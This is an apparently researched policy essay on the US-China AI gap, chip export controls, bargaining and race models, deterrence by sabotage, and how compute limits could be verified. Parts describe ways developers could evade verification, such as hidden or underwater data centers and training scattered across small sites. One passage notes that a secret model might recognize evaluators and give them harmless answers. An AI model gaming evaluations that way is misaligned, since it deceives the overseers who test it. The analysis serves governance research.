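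Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with America. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so for now the open-weight lag is the lag of Chinese open-weight models. But Chinese companies also keep some models closed, and if one of those is better than their open-weight models, the real gap between the countries is shorter.

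Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but the scores are imprecise. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with a plausible range of 141 to 147. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that range covers roughly five months of progress, not much less than the average gap between the two countries.

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares models using a method borrowed from school exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, assuming that the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between them. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 appeared only about two months behind. The choice of test matters this much because the leading models already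 score close to the maximum on some tests. V4 solved 96% of a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament and GPT-5.5 solved 99%, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

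CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that a Chinese model from June performed about as well overall as an American model from the previous December, but in hacking about as well as one from February. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeats the British institute's July estimate of the gap in hacking, which had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

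| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and best public closed models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
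| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, in hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Press reports often give a much smaller gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the gap "has effectively closed," because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. The American lead was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a difference in scores is a poor measure of the gap in time, since three points on a mathematics test where models already score near the maximum may represent many months of work.

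Reports also tend to generalize from one skill. In July, Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that Moonshot's earlier model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests of how well models build the visible part of websites. A week later, the British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never took full control using any of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, while the best models succeeded with about 20.

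Whether China is catching up is less clear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, METR estimates that the task length for recent leading models doubles every three and a half months, faster than either of Mozilla's figures. When doubling speeds up, a follower can stay three months behind and still fall further behind in ability. With a doubling time of seven months, a three-month lag meant that the leader could handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as the follower could, but at METR's latest pace the same lag means tasks 1.8 times as long.

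All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. CAISI did test Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on the browser test. The best public American model in that evaluation scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, so comparing only public models would have missed almost half the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2. Chinese laboratories may also have better models that they haven't released. For public models, a reasonable estimate of the gap at the end of 2026 is three to eight months, but nobody outside the laboratories can reliably estimate it for the rest.

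### Chips and the November rule

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese developers have partly made up for this by using their chips more efficiently. But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If both countries had equally good AI hackers but one could run seven times as many, neither country's generals would consider the two sides equal.

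The H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under license, is older and slower than Nvidia's current products, and China has ordered few. So a promise of more H200s would be worth little to Beijing in negotiations. Beijing would presumably want newer chips, the equipment to make its own, or more freedom to rent chips.

Washington has just restricted renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, filed a new rule on November 16. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as bringing much more scrutiny to chip sales to data centers in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the main provisions:

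- An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries.
- Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license, with an exception for American companies operating there.
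- Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing future supplies.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H200 has a little under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. That is less than half the 2,048 chips of about the same speed that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024. The rule should affect any Chinese company that trains large models abroad, if exporters obey it and BIS can find out which companies are renting which chips.

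BIS (2026) says that the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury directed and wrote the rule. The rule took effect on November 19 and can't have affected the December estimates of the gap, because Chinese developers trained the models in those estimates on chips they already owned or rented. If rented compute was important to these developers, the gap should start to widen during 2027.

How much the gap widens will depend partly on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the year before. On paper, a 910C is about four-fifths as fast as Nvidia's H100, so those chips would be equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. That is fewer than the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Huawei's output is therefore important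 to China, but it couldn't soon replace everything that American export controls are meant to cut off. It may grow faster as the controls tighten, since Chinese companies would have fewer other suppliers.

### Why a lead changes the terms of a deal

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the causes of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should always leave both better off. He gave two main reasons why states fail to reach one. Each side may have private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. The states may also face a commitment problem, in which one can't trust the other to keep its word. He thought a third possible reason, that the two want something they can't divide, was less important.

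An AI race resembles a war in this respect if racing wastes something, through accidents, rushed work or the risk of conflict. Suppose the United States and China could share a value of 100 by cooperating. If they race, the United States can expect 60 and China 30, and the other 10 is lost. Both would be better off with any agreement that gives the United States between 60 and 70 and China the rest. Now suppose the United States pulls further ahead, so that racing would give it 75 and China 10.

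| | United States gets by racing | China gets by racing | Lost by racing | Agreements that both would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current lead | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60–70 for the United States, 30–40 for China |
| Larger lead | 75 | 10 | 15 | 75–90 for the United States, 10–25 for China |

The larger lead makes the terms much worse for China, but a deal is still possible. In this example, there is even a little more to gain from one.

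Agreement is harder to reach when the lead could change after the two sides sign. Suppose they agree today on 65 for the United States and 35 for China. China slows its work, and a few years later the United States finds that it could get 75 by racing. It would then abandon the agreement or insist on at least 75, leaving China with at most 25, less than the 30 it could have had by racing from the start. If China foresees this, it will refuse to sign, and both countries will be worse off.

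If the American value of racing rose only from 60 to 68, China could still hope for as much as 32 from a deal, which is better than the 30 it expects from racing now. The agreement fails once China expects the American value to rise by more than 10, the amount that cooperation saves. Robert Powell showed more generally in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power will shift by more than the cost of fighting. The United States has the same worry about China. If China used a pause to catch up, and its value of racing rose from 30 to more than 40, the United States would end up with less than the 60 it could have had without a deal.

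Both fears are reasonable, given that Epoch AI's estimate of the gap has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. On this theory, a stable eight-month lead would hinder agreement less than a three-month lead that either side expected to change quickly.

Private information can prevent a deal even if the lead is stable. Suppose that Chinese leaders look at public test scores, conclude that they have nearly caught up, and expect 45 from racing instead of 30. American leaders know about stronger unreleased models and still expect 60. Together they now want at least 105 from a deal worth 100, so no terms can satisfy both. The United States could correct the mistake by showing what its best models can do, but that could reveal its methods, and Chinese leaders would have reason to suspect a bluff. Shared tests that both governments trusted would make such a misunderstanding less likely.

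The example assumes that racing is wasteful. A government that expects large benefits from AI soon and thinks the dangers are small may see nothing to gain by slowing down. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" goes further, because it implies that AI is a prize nobody can share. Powell argued that states can still bargain over an indivisible prize, for instance by drawing lots for it instead of fighting. But the loser would have to accept the result, so the states would again face a commitment problem.

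### What a lead does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how careful several teams are when they race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

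The result is simplest for two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader's advantage is *d*, and the teams' hostility is *e*, where 1 means that a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It will do this if it prefers a riskier victory of its own to a safer one by the leader, which is true when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, the highest safety level that doesn't lead the other team to cut its own safety to win.

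Under full hostility, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 raises the level to 0.6. Halving the hostility while the lead stays at 0.2 raises the level to 0.4. This supports the case for a larger American lead, but it also supports the case for better relations, because less hostility raises the safety level just as a larger lead does.

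Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous on average when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But the teams in their model can't negotiate, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Governments could use it to find terms that both would accept, so the finding doesn't necessarily weaken the case for common tests.

The length of the race also matters. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, modeled races in which developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work. If the race can be won quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and everyone else is worse off. In a long race, there is time for accidents and punishment to set those developers back. If the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, the United States and China are in a short race, where restraint is hardest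 to maintain without rules.

None of these models can show what governments will do. They treat each country as a single decision maker, but several companies compete within each country and may cut corners mainly to beat one another.

### Near-equality or a clear lead

People who think agreement requires near-equality can point to nuclear arms control, which became substantial as the Soviet Union approached parity. The numerical example suggests they would be right if politics allowed only equal terms, such as the same ceiling on compute for both countries. If that ceiling gave each side 50, the United States would refuse it as long as it expected 60 from racing, and would refuse more firmly at 75. A country that is well ahead needs uneven terms or compensation to agree.

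In principle, China could accept a freeze that left it behind in exchange for chips or access to American models. But chips would also help China catch up, creating the shift in power that makes the United States afraid to sign. Compensation that doesn't build AI capability, such as lower tariffs, would avoid that problem. The countries therefore don't have to be equal to reach an agreement, but inequality rules out a freeze without compensation.

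The example also gives some support to McGuire's opposite claim, because a larger lead lowers the minimum China would accept from 30 to 10. But it raises the American minimum from 60 to 75, so Washington would ask for more as Beijing became willing to give more. A larger lead also takes time to build. If China believes Washington intends to widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, it has reason to expect that any promise it gets now will soon be worth less. It might settle quickly, before its position gets worse, or it might race harder, steal more or threaten Taiwan. Powell's theory gives more reason to fear the second response, because the weaker side can't rely on terms it obtains today.

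The record since 2023 doesn't favor either claim. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Official talks on AI lapsed then, but the change of president in Washington is a more obvious explanation than the narrow gap. When the two governments reached their September 2026 agreements, China was perhaps three to six months behind. That gap is too large to count as parity, especially in chips, but much smaller than the lead McGuire wants. The size of the gap has therefore probably not mattered much for the easier levels of cooperation. Neither claim has really been tested on verified limits, because the two governments have never come close to agreeing on any.

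tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest a more useful one: what would the gap look like if the United States slowed down? Some Chinese progress is homegrown. The rest depends on the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. An American slowdown would also slow that second part.

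How long an American lead would survive a slowdown could depend heavily on how much of China's progress relies on American progress. If American developers halved their pace and none of China's progress relied on theirs, China would gain half a month every month, and a lead of three to eight months would last six to 16 months. If half of China's progress relied on American progress, China's pace would fall to three-quarters of its current rate, and the lead would last 12 to 32 months. Nobody knows the true share. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention because it plausibly contributes a lot and companies could do much to prevent it. If they did, the United States would have less to fear from a slowdown, whether or not China agreed to one.

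### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that the two countries can restrain each other without an agreement. The paper predicts that a state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage from AI would sabotage the rival's project. It could start with spying and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supplies, and finally bomb them. Since each side knows this, neither should try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

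A credible threat of sabotage could also keep the United States from breaking an agreement. In the earlier example, the United States would break a deal that gave it 65 once racing offered 75. Suppose that successful Chinese sabotage would cut the 75 to 55. If China had at least an even chance of success, the United States could expect no more than 65 from racing. It would then gain nothing by breaking the deal, so China could believe its promise to comply without having to trust the people who made it.

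The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect, because a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. The state must notice the danger in time, and the most worrying advances may be hard to detect. For example, a company that found a much better training method could use it in its existing data centers. Copies of a finished model could also survive an attack on the building where it was trained. In 2025, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized the idea of deterrence by sabotage, partly because they doubted that either side could be confident that sabotage would work or that the conflict would stay limited.

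A wide or uncertain gap makes these problems worse. The follower then has the strongest motive to attack but knows the least about how far along the leader is. It may wait too long for proof, or act on a rumor and start a war over an ordinary training run. Faster AI progress would leave less time to check. Sabotaging a rival's AI projects also wouldn't stop other dangers, such as a terrorist group using an open-weight model.

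Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that deterrence needs communication. They want states to make clear which projects would provoke an attack, and to build large data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Even a strategy that relies on threats would therefore need regular talks. It would also need an incident channel, because if an American data center failed during a crisis, Washington would have to find out quickly whether China had attacked it or an engineer had made a mistake.

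## Whether an agreement could be verified, and for how long

Whether the two countries rely on threats or on a treaty, each has to know what the other is building. Vice President JD Vance said he was unsure about a pause in dangerous AI development because China might keep going if the United States stopped. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on checking what AI chips have done, quotes the remark.

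Sullivan calls verification "more vexing" for AI than for nuclear weapons, since algorithms are harder to count than warheads. AI needs algorithms, data and compute. People can copy and hide algorithms and data, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects that come from a few factories, draw power and give off heat. Most proposals for verified limits therefore concentrate on chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips, that all computing in known data centers is accounted for, that declared models were trained the way their developers described, and that those models pass the tests the agreement requires. A government that wants to cheat will look for the task that inspectors do least well.

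### Counting chips and finding data centers

New chips are the easiest to count. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could already follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data center, and that governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor.

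Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further work. Even a good sales record may not show where a chip is now, and smuggled chips may not appear in the records at all.

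Inspectors can also look for data centers in satellite images. A data center with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually sheds the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. This makes it stand out, because it needs only about 2,000 square meters, and 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an image-search program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

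Those results apply to owners who aren't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could fully rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. A state might even put its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal such a site, and notes it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model. The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single study that used public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

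### Checking what the chips did

Finding a data center doesn't reveal whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The simplest remedy is to send inspectors, who can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and, as a last resort, confirm that the power is off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. But inspectors can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, and neither government would want the other's inspectors in its military data centers.

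Engineers have proposed a way to confirm what a training run did without handing the model to a rival:

1. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to its code, its data and saved copies of the model. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the files but would no longer match if someone changed them.
2. The developer later sends the files, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both countries have inspected and whose contents neither can read.
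3. Computers there repeat parts of the training and check that the results match the saved copies.
4. Sensors at the original site measure power use or network traffic, so that inspectors can compare the declared work with everything the chips did. If the chips were busy for 90 days and the declared training took 60, the developer has to explain the other 30.

This would catch a company that secretly trained a larger model at a known site, but it could miss violations smaller than the measurement error. It would not find undeclared chips, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves outside its scope. Testing the finished model is difficult too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that AI's abilities are growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. Inspectors would also have to check that the developer hadn't submitted a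 weaker model in place of the real one.

Some checks could run on the AI chips themselves. Several leading chips already have confidential computing, a security feature that can prove to an outsider which program ran without exposing the data. New features could report a chip's location or stop it from working without a license. But each country would have to trust features designed by the other's chipmakers, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so each side could suspect a hidden back door. Older chips that lack the features would need to be replaced or monitored separately.

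A secret project may be easier to discover through the people who work on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests asylum for informants and their families, and rewards modeled on an American program for reporting securities violations, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if many of the best disappeared from public work. Whether anyone informs depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Rewards and asylum would probably work less well in China, where an engineer who exposed a state project would take an enormous risk. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will also need fewer people, leaving fewer potential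 informants.

### How long the tools would take to build

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University, gives the fullest estimates of how long verification systems would take to build.

| Method | What exists today | Time needed for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracing chips | Sales records and public estimates of ownership | Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible now, but give no time for tracing old ones |
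| Locating data centers | Satellite images, which work well above about 10 megawatts | No published estimate for finding smaller sites |
| On-site inspection | Methods borrowed from other industries and treaties, but no right to enter AI sites | Comparatively short once governments agree |
| Confirming training runs | Prototypes and demonstrations | Perhaps several months for the monitoring devices, and a few years for a full system |
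| Devices built into chips | Confidential computing on some leading chips | Several years before chips with new features make up a meaningful share |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Intelligence agencies, and reward programs that governments could copy | Little preparation |

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing if governments adopted them today, but that verification would be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Those five years begin only when the effort does. The estimate is fairly cautious because it assumes that algorithms will improve rapidly and that developers can train large models across many small sites. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on many unsolved problems. More than a year later, Barnett (2026) wrote in *The Closing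 Window* that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and become able to withstand attacks by governments.

If a serious effort began in January 2027, five years would end in December 2031. That is before the later of Kissinger's two limits, May 2033, but long after the earlier one, May 2028. An agreement signed before the five years were up would have to depend mainly on inspectors, satellites and informants.

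Limits on AI weapons are much harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of work, because the devices are mobile and armed forces keep their workings secret. Neither country can therefore reliably check whether the other is keeping Trump and Xi's November 2026 agreement to involve a human in any major military operation.

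### A limit of 10^26 operations

A limit on compute works only while dangerous models need a lot of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations. If the two governments banned runs above that number, a 90-day run at the limit would need about 32,000 H100 chips, assuming each can do about 10^15 operations a second and the developer gets 40% of that in practice. That is enough chips for satellites to find if the owner isn't hiding them.

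Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years (10^26 divided by 3^5, or 243). About 130 H100s could do that in 90 days, and they would nearly fit in one container. The number of chips needed would fall below 10,000, the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, after little more than a year.

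The most recently published rate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is 3.22 times a year, which gives about 2.9 × 10^23. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 6.75 times, so the figure after five years could be anywhere from about 10^25, which would take 3,700 chips, to 7 × 10^21, which would take three. The rate comes from a 2025 analysis of the falling price of running open-weight models, apparently *The Price of Progress* (2025), which rounds it to three. The cost of running a model is only a rough guide to the compute needed to train one.

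Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50 times. Estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about ten, but its individual results ranged from two to 400, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

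| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after five years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | About 130 for 90 days |
| 3.22 times | 2.9 × 10^23 | About 90 for 90 days |
| 10 times | 10^21 | One for a month |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^17 | One for about five minutes |

The 60-fold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which weighted the trends at different levels of ability. After five years at that rate, a model that took 32,000 chips three months to train would take one chip five minutes. That is hardly believable, so the rate probably can't continue that long. But the threefold figure may be too low for 2026, since Cotra and Denain found that pretraining has improved much faster this year. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use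 of compute.

If the governments left the limit at 10^26 operations, inspectors could still watch the large sites, but the models allowed under the limit would keep improving. If training efficiency tripled each year, a legal run in five years could produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10^28 operations to train today. If the governments kept lowering the limit to compensate, inspectors would have many more places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would set low limits from the start, banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s.

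A limit on results, such as the pretraining loss that Pachocki proposes as a shared measure, would avoid this choice, because developers couldn't get around it by training more efficiently. But inspectors would then need access to the model itself, which is much more sensitive than a count of chips. Loss also leaves out the later stages of training, as Kaplan points out, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model more dangerous.

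### Scattered training and Chinese-made chips

A developer could also cheat by spreading a large training run over many small sites. The 32,000 chips in the example would fill 320 containers of 100 chips each, none of which would look unusual in satellite images. The sites would have to exchange data, and Barnett suggests that internet providers could watch for the traffic pattern, though a skilled developer might disguise it. He also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. The developer would still have to buy just as many chips, so tracing sales becomes more important as satellites become less useful. Tracing would not be enough if the developer could use the million or so chips that may remain unaccounted for, about 30 times as many as the run needs.

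Chips made in China are especially hard to track. Outsiders can follow TSMC's output because its customers and suppliers are well known, but they know much less about chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers. An agreement could put inspectors in those factories, and Scher includes SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, among the few companies whose production they would have to monitor. Without Chinese consent, American officials would have to estimate the output. American chip restrictions may make that harder, because when a Chinese company switches from Nvidia to Huawei, its chip purchases no longer appear in the records that Western analysts use.

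### Models that are already out, or never come out

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, governments trying to stop people from using a dangerous one would have to monitor every computer able to run it. Barnett writes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Users can also train open-weight models further, so MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for additional training.

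A rule against a dangerous ability would not work for long unless it also covered the publication of model weights. Open-weight models currently trail closed American ones by roughly three to eight months, so an ability that first appears in a closed model could be freely available within the year. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would at least be easy to verify, because any violation would be public. It could prevent future releases but not reverse earlier ones, and it would fall most heavily on Chinese companies, which publish the best open-weight models.

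Baker and colleagues point out that testing public products would miss a secret model used for hacking or propaganda, and that a dishonest developer might recognize the testers and give them harmless answers. The most important secret use may be AI research, since a company could use an unreleased model to build a better one. If inspectors found such a model and ordered the company to delete it, they couldn't confirm that every copy was gone. Developers routinely save many copies during training, and Barnett describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem. He concludes that an agreement would have to prevent dangerous models from being trained.

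Barnett also sorts these changes by how hard they would be to reverse. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and officials could in principle track down scattered chips, though with difficulty. More efficient training methods and released models are almost impossible to take back. Barnett works for MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so he has a reason to stress urgency. But his argument does not depend on a particular date, and he says nobody knows where the point of no return is.

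### Why the largest data centers may stay decisive

The calculation for 10^26 operations assumes that efficiency gains help small developers as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this, because it attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow: the switch from an older model design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A secret project with 100 chips would therefore gain much less from these changes than a company with 100,000 chips.

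The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, by the time a hidden cluster could produce a model as good as those of 2026, the large data centers would be producing far better ones. Governments could use these better models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploited them. On this view, inspectors can tolerate many small violations as long as they watch the few sites that produce the most powerful models.

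This is a good argument for watching the large sites, but it is less reassuring about dangers that don't depend on who is ahead. A model that can help someone make a virus stays dangerous even when better models exist. A strict limit would also stop the large sites from moving ahead, which would make it easier for a hidden project to catch up. But such a limit might slow the efficiency gains too, if most of them come from scaling up. The evidence for that is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolated to 10^23.

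A limit on large training runs also wouldn't stop small-scale research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, a number he considers effectively undetectable. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would still need more chips to learn which of its methods work at scale.

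Verified limits are therefore likely to come too late for the abilities of today's models, but they could still be useful for abilities that models don't yet have. Suppose a verification system were ready at the end of 2029. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 32,000 H100s today would then take about 1,200, and at the tenfold rate about 32. Both are well below what satellites can reliably find. If the governments want to control an ability by limiting compute, they have to choose one that will still need a large data center when verification begins.

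### Cooperation that needs no inspectors

Regular talks need no verification, since each government can see whether the other attends. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, recommends steps of this kind: official talks on military AI, a summit that includes AI, and more technical experts in unofficial meetings.

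An incident channel doesn't need inspectors either. A government that receives a warning can check it on its own networks, and the sender would lose some credibility if the warning were false. A channel that automatically detects emergencies inside the other country's data centers would be harder to build. Harack and colleagues consider such detection impossible to verify today and think it might be achievable only after five years of work.

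Shared testing standards need verification only if one country relies on the other's results. American and Chinese experts can agree on a test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons, and each government can use it on its own companies' models without inspection by the other. Each can also test the other country's open-weight models, because anyone can download them. But if Washington treated a Chinese company's passing score on a closed model as proof of safety, it would need to know that the company had tested the same model it was using.

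## How long agreements take, and what the two governments have agreed since 2023

Talks, warnings and common tests can work without inspectors, but governments still have to negotiate them. The Cold War is the best guide to how long that takes when rivals both have a dangerous new technology. Some American-Soviet agreements took about six months and others took years, depending mostly on how much each side had to give up.

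### Five Cold War negotiations

| Negotiation | Formal talks | Time to agree | What sped it up or slowed it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | From June 1946, deadlocked by December | Never agreed | Neither side would take the first risky step |
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | December 1962 to June 1963 | 6 months | Fear after the Cuban missile crisis |
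| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 to July 1968 | Almost 3 years | A shared wish to keep the bomb from others, but a dispute over West Germany |
| SALT I, on missiles and missile defenses | November 1969 to May 1972 | 2.5 years | Rough equality in missiles, but disputes over which weapons to count |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | October 1971 to May 1972 | 7 months | Collisions between warships, and a narrow subject |

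In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. The United States would destroy its own bombs, but only after the authority was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterward. Whichever side moved first would have been exposed if the other did not follow through. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

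The hotline between Washington and Moscow took much less time to agree on. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. American officials had suggested better communications earlier that year without result, but after the crisis both governments wanted them. They signed an agreement eight months later, on June 20, 1963. An annex specified the telegraph circuits and the cities they would pass through. The line, which connected teleprinters rather than telephones, opened 71 days after the signing, on August 30.

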